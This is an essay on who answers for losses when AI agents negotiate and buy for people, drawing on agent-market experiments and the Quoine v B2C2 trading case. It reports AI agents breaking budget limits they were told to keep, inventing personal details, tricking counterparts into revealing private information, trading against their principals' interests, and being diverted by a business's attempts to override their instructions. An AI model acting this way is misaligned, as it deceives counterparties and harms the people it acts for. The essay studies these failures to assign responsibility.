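# Accountability when AI agents trade with other AI agents

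## What accountability requires when AI agents deal with each other

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as making offers or payments, without a person approving each step. People and companies now use agents to search, bargain, buy and pay on their behalf. The other side of the deal is often an agent too, and researchers have begun to run experiments on bargaining between agents. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. The deployer is the company that puts the agent into use or offers it to users, and the provider is the company that builds the AI model or the agent. When a deal between two agents goes wrong, somebody has to bear the loss, and somebody ought to explain what happened. Deciding who is harder than in an ordinary sale, because the deal may have closed before any person saw it.

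### An example

Suppose Ana tells the shopping agent on her phone to buy a laptop for at most $900. The agent finds an online shop, whose own agent opens at $940 and comes down to $880. The shop's agent relies on a product description that a third company's agent wrote from a supplier's data sheet. The description lists 32 gigabytes of memory, but the laptop that arrives has 16. The shop refuses to take it back because Ana's agent accepted a "final sale" term.

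At least six parties might have to answer for this:

- Ana, who gave the instruction and did not rule out goods she couldn't return
- the app company, which deployed her agent
- the provider of the AI model on which her agent runs
- the shop, which deployed the selling agent and took her money
- the shop's supplier, whose data sheet may have been wrong or unclear
- the description service, whose agent wrote the false figure

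Each party has a defence. Ana never saw the term, the app company's agent kept to her budget, the shop had paid a specialist for its descriptions, and the supplier never dealt with Ana.

### Attribution, liability, responsibility and accountability

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things here. Attribution links an agent's action to a person. If the records show that Ana's agent accepted the offer on her behalf, the acceptance counts as hers. A United Nations model law supplies a rule for this step. Attribution alone does not settle liability, which is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a loss. Liability can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy. For example, the shop might owe Ana a refund even if its staff took every reasonable care.

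Moral responsibility concerns blame and praise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) describes a morally responsible person as a rightful candidate for reward or punishment, whether or not either follows. It distinguishes this from merely causing something. A scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin has caused the deaths that follow, but few would condemn her for them. In Ana's case, if people at the description service knew that their agent filled gaps in data sheets with guesses, and sold the service anyway, they are candidates for blame in a way that the shop's staff probably are not.

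Accountability is the least settled of these terms. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that counted 113 conceptions of it. The common core the paper finds is a relation between someone who must give an account and someone entitled to demand it. In the first of three phases, the first party explains its conduct. The second party then questions and challenges the explanation, and finally reaches a judgment and may impose consequences, such as compensation, a sanction, or a change that stops the failure from happening again.

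The shop can be liable without being accountable. It could refund Ana's $880 without anyone asking where the 32-gigabyte figure came from, and the next customer could buy the same laptop on the same description.

### Three questions to ask of any case

For Ana to get both a remedy and an explanation, someone must be able to name a person or company behind each agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds harder cases, where the owner dies and the agent keeps running, or the owner hides behind anonymous shell companies. Ana's case is easier because every agent in it belongs to an ordinary business, though she may not know that the description service exists.

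Accountability also requires that someone can trace the harmful act. The wrong figure might have been in the data sheet, the description agent might have invented it, or the shop's agent might have matched the right description to the wrong machine. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that connecting an outcome with all the actions that led to it is hard even for a single agent, and likely harder with many. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that when agents set off one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that make it hard to assign clearly.

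The last question is whether the person behind the agent could have foreseen the harm or stopped it. With a perfect log, Ana could find out which agent wrote the wrong figure, but she would still have the laptop. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes the general point that a record of a system's actions is useful only for forensics unless there is a way to intervene while the system runs.

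### When it seems that nobody is to blame

Even when records are complete and every agent can be traced to a named party, there may be no one it is fair to blame. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued this about machines that learn in *The responsibility gap*. He held that a person can be fairly blamed only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives in light of them. As long as an ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, the operator has control and answers for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers. But when a machine changes its own rules during use, neither party can predict its behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could neither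 predict nor prevent what happened. Matthias called such cases, in which nobody has enough control to take responsibility, a responsibility gap. He did not think society could escape it by giving up the machines.

Most agents built on language models do not retrain themselves while they shop, so they only partly fit Matthias's description. But he also observed that the behaviour of such machines depends more and more on what they encounter in use, and this is true of shopping agents too. Ana's agent dealt with another company's agent, and no one at the app company could have listed in advance everything the other agent might send.

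The main reply is that people remain responsible for choosing to use what they cannot predict. Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. Although the driver has no control over the car during the seizure, most people would hold the driver responsible for having known the risk, weighed it and set off. On this view, people are responsible if they helped cause the harm, were able to deliberate, and knew or should have known what might happen. Blycha and colleagues find a similar idea in negligence law, where the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the precise way it happens need not be. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk. They also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

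The dispute is about how much a person needs to know to be held responsible. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing how many elevators perform near their best doesn't guarantee that a particular one won't make an error. For Lauwaert and Oimann, it is enough to know the kind of accident that can happen. They have the stronger argument about companies, since a business that handles a million purchases can measure its error rate, reduce it and set money aside for the remaining errors. Matthias himself allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly warning of the dangers. Lauwaert and Oimann's argument is weaker for Ana, who makes one purchase and has no such figures. They also concede that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Two agents from different companies might together cause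 such harm, even if each had passed its own company's tests.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Sometimes so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought that the usual solutions, which rely on hierarchy or on collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person's responsibility by what they caused and chose.

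Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the problem with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was faulty. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out what each was responsible for and to what extent. Ana's laptop looks more like the ferry than the elevator. An unclear data sheet, an agent that guesses, a shop that doesn't check and an app that accepts final-sale terms could each have contributed. Better records would help to sort out who was responsible for what, but only if someone was responsible in the first place.

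People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, while the technology's reputation is protected. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expected those perceptions to influence liability.

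In commerce, the person at risk is the employee who monitors agents' deals on a screen, or the customer who taps "approve" on a summary that doesn't mention the sale is final. An approval step like that records a person's name but gives that person hardly any control over the deal.

### Why chains and speed matter

A handoff is the point at which one agent passes instructions, data or a task to another. Two handoffs mattered in Ana's purchase, the one from the description agent to the shop's agent and the one from the shop's agent to hers. If each handoff goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* go right is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 98% for two handoffs, 90.4% for ten and 61% for fifty. With ten handoffs, almost one deal in ten contains an error, even though each handoff looks reliable.

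Errors may not be independent, since agents that run on the same model may fail on the same inputs. But the result for ten handoffs can't be much worse if the errors are related. If each handoff goes right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten do is between 90% and 99%, however the errors are related. When errors coincide, fewer deals go wrong, but those that do may go wrong at several points at once, and a later agent is less likely to catch the mistake.

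The agents' speed limits what a supervisor can do about this. An agent that closes a deal every two seconds closes 1,800 in an hour. If someone checks its work hourly, a fault that starts just after one check can affect all 1,800 deals before the next. Reading every deal is hardly practical, because at thirty seconds each, one hour's deals would take fifteen hours to review. If every deal depends on ten handoffs, about 170 deals go wrong each hour at the error rate above.

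Matthias had seen the same difficulty in a group of sixteen elevators, where too many variables change too fast for a person to control them in real time. People can still act before the agent starts. The app company could cap what an agent spends in an hour, or require it to stop and ask before accepting a final sale. Whether somebody could have prevented a harm will often depend on choices like these.

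### The main answers on offer

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) gives a formal argument that assigning responsibility to individual parties must sometimes fail. It sets four conditions: parties answer only for what they helped cause, nobody answers for more than they could foresee, at least one party bears a real share, and the shares add up to the whole. It proves, within a mathematical model, that no scheme can meet all four once the agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. For example, if four parties could each foresee at most a fifth of an outcome, their shares add up to at most four fifths, and nobody answers for the rest. The theorem doesn't apply to Ana's purchase, which involves no such loop. Courts also don't have to accept all four conditions, since some rules impose liability without fault. But anyone who proposes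 a scheme for highly autonomous agents has to say which condition to relax.

Four answers dominate the debate:

- The user answers. Under the common-law approach that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) surveys, what an agent does on instruction binds its principal, and Ana would keep the laptop and the loss.
- The companies behind the agents answer. A panel of English legal experts took a step this way in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*: the more a system can do without human input, the likelier its developer is to be liable.
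- The agents themselves answer, alongside their principals or in their place, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes; Lauwaert and Oimann object that there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect.
- Everyone shares the loss and nobody looks for fault, through taxes or through insurance, which Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggested that people might have to buy before letting their agents speak in public.

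## Experiments in which AI agents bargain for buyers and sellers

Ana's laptop is an invented example, but the AI company Anthropic has run a real market in which agents did all the buying and selling. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office took part in December 2025. Each first talked for less than ten minutes with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent and gave every participant $100 to spend. The agents then advertised goods, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without going back to the participants for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

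The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers trading with colleagues, so they had little reason to cheat, and anyone with a complaint could find the person behind the other agent.

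That market was one of four that Anthropic ran at the same time, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after they had filled in a survey. The real market was one of the two all-Opus markets, so no participant actually bore the losses from weaker agents in the mixed markets.

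### Losses that nobody notices

Stronger agents got better prices. By comparing items that sold in more than one market, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the price gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities, because the agents chose their own deals.

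The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. These averages can hide a lot of perceived unfairness, because ratings at opposite ends of the scale cancel out.

Participants' rankings of their results are a better test. Anthropic showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the outcomes. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus outcome and 11 preferred the Haiku one. If nobody could tell the difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. With so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so some participants may still have sensed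 that they were worse off. But they could compare all four outcomes side by side, which ordinary customers can't do.

This matters for accountability because nobody has to explain a loss until someone asks about it, and people don't ask about losses they haven't noticed. The bike's owner, seeing only the $38, would have had no reason to think $65 was possible. Better records wouldn't have helped much, because every message about the bike was already on Slack, and a reader would probably have seen ordinary haggling. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only their outcomes. People in Project Deal saw the outcomes and still had trouble judging them.

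Anthropic found the loss only because it had run the same sale twice with different agents. A company with many customers could run similar tests or compare the prices that its cheaper and more expensive agents get, and so could a regulator. Individual customers can't, and few would pursue a complaint over $2.45, although such losses would total $2.45 million over a million purchases.

It's hard to call this kind of loss misconduct, because the other side just bargained well. The users' instructions don't seem to be the cause either. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The model made the difference, and in a shopping app the deployer usually chooses the model. If the deployer tells customers that its free agent bargains worse than its paid one, a customer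 who picks the free one has accepted the risk. If the deployer knows this and doesn't tell them, it is much more responsible for the loss. The market's operator could also require agents to disclose which model they run on, though most customers wouldn't know how to use that information.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

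Instructions did have some effect. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their people had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one. Unless the employee had asked for this, the agent was failing its principal, and the employee would have had as much trouble noticing as the owner of the bike.

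### A poor purchase and a false statement

When the participants in Project Deal met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The seller had done nothing wrong. The agent had only a short interview to work from and could not ask whether the buyer wanted a second one. His instructions were incomplete, but few people would think to list everything they don't need. Most of the fault seems to lie in the design, which gave him no chance to correct the mistake before the deal closed.

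Project Swap suggests that this kind of missing information is a general problem. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how well each agent could predict its person's ranking after a five-minute chat. The agents put pairs of books in the same order as their people 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would get 50%. The market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their people, and much less because of how they traded.

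Anthropic has been considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, 凤凰网 reports. It has also explored asking users to sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. Such a document would help show whether an agent had exceeded its instructions. It probably wouldn't have prevented the snowboard purchase, which apparently broke no instruction.

A different problem arose when one employee's agent offered colleagues a free day with her dog. Another employee's agent replied late, explaining that "life got busy with moving into my new place" and mentioning a chair it had there. The agent had made up both the move and the chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into the role of a person chatting online. The day with the dog went ahead and nobody was harmed, but Anthropic notes that such inventions show the risk of using this kind of system without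 further safeguards.

The snowboard case harmed only the agent's own principal, who had agreed to use the agent and had given it instructions. A false statement can harm the other party, who neither agreed to use the agent nor instructed it. If an agent selling a bike falsely says it has new brakes, the buyer cannot influence that agent or see how it works, and the seller may not know about the claim either. Since nobody told the agent to make the claim, the fault looks like the agent's, and the provider and deployer are the ones who can explain and fix it. Whether the deal still binds the seller is a separate legal question.

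False statements are easier to investigate than poor bargains because an investigator can compare the recorded message with the facts. Newer models haven't removed the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) still described agents as susceptible to confabulation, which means stating invented things as fact.

### Broken budgets and endless bargaining

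Ana's agent kept to her limit of $900. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents break such limits. It simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate at real retail prices. The buyer's agent knew its budget and was told never to exceed it. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had estimated, and was told never to sell below it.

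Nine models from OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba played both buyer and seller, against each other and against themselves. With 50 products and five budget levels, the design has 20,250 negotiations. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. A negotiation ended when the buyer accepted or walked away, or after 30 rounds.

Weaker agents again got worse prices. Compared with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger bargainers, prices were 1 to 2% higher when the buyer used a weaker model and 7 to 14% lower when the seller did. In Project Deal the two effects were about equal. If the simulation is the better guide, a weak agent would hurt a shop more than a customer, but a shop can more easily afford a strong one.

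At the lowest budget, no proper deal was possible. If a phone costs the shop $500 and the buyer has $400, any sale breaks at least one agent's instructions, so the agents should give up, but many didn't. The table shows how often each model broke its limit, as a share of all its negotiations in that role.

| Model | Released | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 11.76% | 7.91% |
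| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2024 | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2025 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.36% | 1.79% |

Models went over budget only at the three budget levels below the retail price. At those levels, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, must have overspent in nearly 20% of negotiations. People with little money to spare would therefore face the greatest risk.

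Better bargainers made fewer mistakes overall, but they didn't always follow instructions better. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator in the study, yet it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Some of the recorded overruns may be measurement errors, because GPT-4o read the conversations and decided when the buyer had agreed and at what price.

The buyer's prompt stated the budget limit several times, once with the word "important" in capitals, so overspending looks like the agent's fault. Each side had only one agent, which made it easy to identify the one responsible. A deployer can also prevent overspending without improving the agent. If Ana's payment account rejects any charge above $900, the agent can't make a purchase above that amount even if it ignores her instructions. A shop can protect itself in the same way by blocking sales below a minimum price.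 A company that relies on the agent's obedience alone should have to explain why it chose not to use such a cheap safeguard.

When buyers' agents had budgets 20% above the retail price, some of them paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, this often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it. The seller's agent then made offers near that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

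Who was at fault depends on the instructions given to the buyer's agent. According to the paper, the agent was told not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but the full prompt in the appendix contains only a general warning against revealing its strategy. The agent disobeyed if it received the specific instruction. Otherwise, whoever wrote the prompt left a gap that a sensible human shopper would have filled. The seller's agent took advantage of the disclosure, but it was following its own instructions to get the highest price it could.

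Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, since a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only make deals at a discount. Still, a user might be wise to give an agent a limit below the most they would pay.

Other negotiations never reached a result because buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues call this a deadlock. It was most common among weaker buyer models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The agent is at fault for not recognising that no deal was possible. The damage is small, mostly wasted time and computing power, and the market's operator could limit it further by ending talks once neither side has changed its position for a few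 rounds.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a newer study of supply-chain contracts, reports that agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the gains that the best possible deals would have produced. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The study did not repeat the earlier experiment, and a high rate of agreement is good only when a deal makes sense. At the lowest budget in the 2025 study, such a rate would have meant that one side's agent broke its instructions in nearly every negotiation.

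According to the same paper, Walmart already uses AI agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### First offers and long lists

An agent also has to find a seller before it can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), produced mostly by Microsoft, used a simulated market to study the whole process, from search to payment. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, wrote to the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. The models dated from May 2024 to September 2025.

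A typical customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, the meal is worth $22 to the customer. A suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives a utility of $12. A restaurant that charges $8 but has no live music gives a utility of −$8, because the customer has paid for something that doesn't meet the request.

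GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total when they were given the three businesses that best matched the request. Results were worse when the agents had to run a more realistic search themselves, but the leading commercial models still did better than a strategy of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes on its menu.

When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

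Bansal and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from both the agents' limits and their own design. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses has more text to process, and the first offers it receives are more likely to be bad, which matters because the agents strongly favored the first offer. They chose it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10 to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer.

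Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a better one arrives soon after the agent has paid. The agent failed to compare offers, but the market also let it buy before other offers had arrived. The customers' instructions were not at fault, since they asked for the lowest-priced offer that met every requirement, and the fast businesses did nothing wrong by replying quickly. A market operator could fix much of this by collecting offers for a set time and then presenting them together. Once the operator knows about the problem and has an easy remedy, responsibility shifts towards the operator.

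People may never notice this loss either. The customer gets a suitable meal at an acceptable price and has no reason to ask about the other offers. A restaurant that replied second with a better price loses the sale without learning why, and it has no contract with the customer or the company behind the customer's agent. If the pattern lasts, businesses will gain more from investing in faster replies than in better food.

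Bansal and colleagues also tested what happened when a business tried to manipulate customers' agents, using methods that ranged from false advertising to attempts to override an agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and some smaller models were much more vulnerable, and certain attacks often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The business is plainly to blame for the attempt, but a deployer that keeps using a vulnerable model after tests like these can hardly say it could not have foreseen the loss.

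Blame is harder to assign when the dishonesty starts with the other side's agent. Michelle Vaccaro, a researcher at Harvard Business School, has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, according to 凤凰网. In one of them, an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information. If a shop's agent did this to Ana's agent without being told to, the shop would have gained from a trick that nobody there had planned. Ana would have no reason to care whether the shop had planned it, but the shop's staff would want to know why their agent had done it and would probably have to ask the provider.

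## Quoine v B2C2: a mistaken trade between two programs

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether a bad deal between two programs was binding, a question nobody had to answer in the experiments. The programs were much simpler than the agents there, and had traded cryptocurrency in the middle of the night at about 250 times the market rate. The judges knew of no earlier case in which anyone had tried to escape an algorithmic trade by arguing that one side was mistaken.

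### How the trades happened

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange where customers swapped bitcoin, ether and other currencies. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers could always trade. Its Quoter program took prices from other exchanges and placed these offers automatically. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company did about 98% of the market-making there.

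B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market maker. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software almost alone. The software calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange and would have stopped working without enough of them. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The trades came about in five steps:

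1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no warning, because someone had disabled the alert.
2. Over the next six days, customers used up the existing offers, and the order book (the list of open offers) thinned out.
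3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to speculate. The platform continually checked whether they could afford to buy it back at the prices in the order book. On 19 April, with few offers left, it calculated that they couldn't.
4. Without contacting either customer, the platform began buying ether for them at the best available price, however high that was.
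5. B2C2's software, short of data, had fallen back on 10 bitcoin per ether. Once the cheaper offers had gone, B2C2's were the best available, and the platform accepted them.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin. The lack of offers made the two customers look unable to pay, and then made them buy at B2C2's fallback price. A customer who owed 100 ether needed 4 bitcoin to buy it back at the market rate and 1,000 bitcoin at the fallback price. The platform also had no check on whether a customer had enough money to cover a trade. It sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

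At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued in May 2017, and the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) ruled in its favour. Quoine appealed and lost on the main claim by four judges to one.

The failure was easy to trace because both programs had known owners, the exchange could identify the parties to each trade, and the forgotten update explained what followed. The judges disagreed about whether B2C2 could keep the bitcoin when no person had known of the trades.

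### What the law means by a mistake

The law usually holds people to a bad bargain. Unilateral mistake is a narrow exception that applies when one side is mistaken and the other side knows it. Suppose a seller means to quote a price per piece but writes "per pound". A buyer who knows the market notices the mistake, says nothing and accepts. A court won't enforce that deal, because the buyer knew the seller didn't mean to offer those terms.

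Singapore has two versions of the rule. At common law, the mistake must concern a fundamental term of the contract, such as the price, and the other side must actually have known about it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed. The second version comes from equity, a more flexible set of rules that courts developed to prevent injustice. It requires only constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person would have known of the mistake, but the other side must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until someone has it set aside, and a court can refuse to set it aside if third parties would suffer.

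One party's wrong assumption about the background to a contract is not enough to void it at common law. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a claim while mistaken about the date a ship had finished unloading. The other side noticed the mistake and kept quiet. The settlement still bound the company because the date was not one of its terms.

The rule on mistake assumes that someone on the other side could notice the mistake, but when the programs traded, neither B2C2 nor the two customers knew that there was a deal, let alone at what price. The court held that a contract still forms when one program accepts another's offer, relying on an English case about insurers whose software issued policies they hadn't seen. It was harder to say whether anyone knew of the mistake. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal scholars whom the court quoted, noted that if nobody knows of a trade, nobody can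 know that it is a mistake, and anyone who trades by program would be immune from the rule. But they also thought it unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a mistake that hadn't happened yet.

### The majority's test

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. A court could therefore trace the price back to Boonen's reason for choosing it. The majority asked whether, when writing the program, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The majority didn't require him to have foreseen the particular accident.

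The court considers what the programmer and whoever runs the program knew at any time from the writing of the program until the contract forms. If B2C2 had learned on 18 April that the exchange was failing and had left its software on to profit, it could not have relied on Boonen's innocence when he wrote the program a year earlier.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions. He knew that the order book could empty but thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he had never considered customers who traded with borrowed money. He had also cut the price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, which he would have had little reason to do if he hoped to profit from other people's errors. He changed the software's code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's password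 change, but the trial judge accepted that this was a coincidence.

Quoine argued that the morning email proved Boonen knew there had been a mistake. The majority answered that the email showed only what he knew after the trades, and that someone who had designed his program to exploit such a breakdown wouldn't have reacted that way. It agreed with the trial judge that the fallback price was "opportunistic" but not "sinister".

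The majority also found no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as designed and produced the prices they were meant to produce. The two customers' mistake was to assume that Quoine's platform would not fail. The trial judge had disagreed, but the dissenting appeal judge agreed with the majority on this point, so all five appeal judges thought the common-law version of the rule couldn't help Quoine.

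### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades in equity. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have attributed the trades to anything but a fundamental error. No reasonable trader could have, and B2C2 itself recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the trades.

Mance objected mainly that the majority's test leaves out the facts that normally decide such cases. The buyer who reads "per pound" recognises the slip because he knows the market that day. The majority instead examined what Boonen had thought about trades at the fallback price in general when he wrote the program, in or before June 2016. On that approach, a programmer keeps the windfall if he can point to one conceivable innocent reason for such a trade. Boonen's reason was that the market might do something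 "unfathomable", which it had not done that night or at any time before.

The trial judge had called it artificial to ask what people would have thought, since everyone had chosen to trade through programs. Mance replied that using a program doesn't mean agreeing to whatever it does when a system breaks down. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He also saw nothing strange in asking what people would have thought, because courts already interpret contracts by what reasonable people would have understood.

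Quoine's carelessness didn't change his mind. The same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable, and people who make mistakes are often at fault to some degree. B2C2 would have lost only a gain it had never expected. He compared the case with an earlier one of his own, in which a man bought a car and kept the valuable number plate that the seller had left on it by mistake. The buyer had done nothing wrong during the sale, but he had to pay for the plate because he refused to return it once he knew of the mistake.

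The majority answered that the parties could have bargained for a right to review their trades but hadn't. A court that took a "last look" on their behalf would be changing the arrangement they had chosen. *Contract Law and Technological Disruption* (Brownsword and DiMatteo, 2025), a long critique of the case, also treats the decision to rely on technology as the case's central point. Certainty matters in fast markets because one trade leads to others. Before Quoine reversed the payments, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin. Mance dealt with this by relying on equity, which lets a court protect later buyers, and he noted that nobody had argued that these sales barred relief.

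Mance's test works better for obvious errors because it doesn't depend on what a programmer remembers thinking, and no trader would defend a price 250 times the market rate. The test is harder to apply when the price is closer to normal, and neither approach would help the seller in Project Deal whose bike went for $38 instead of $65. The majority's result has the advantage of leaving the loss, at least at first, with the company that forgot the update, ran without an alert and never checked whether its customers could pay. If Quoine had been free to cancel, it would have had less reason to fix these failures.

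### Why the exchange lost

B2C2 sued Quoine, not the two customers. The contracts to buy and sell ether were between B2C2 and the customers, but Quoine had a separate contract with every user of its platform. That contract, which Quoine wrote, described filled orders as "irreversible". Quoine broke it by reversing the trades. Quoine argued that the word bound only the users, but the court found nothing in the clause that exempted Quoine.

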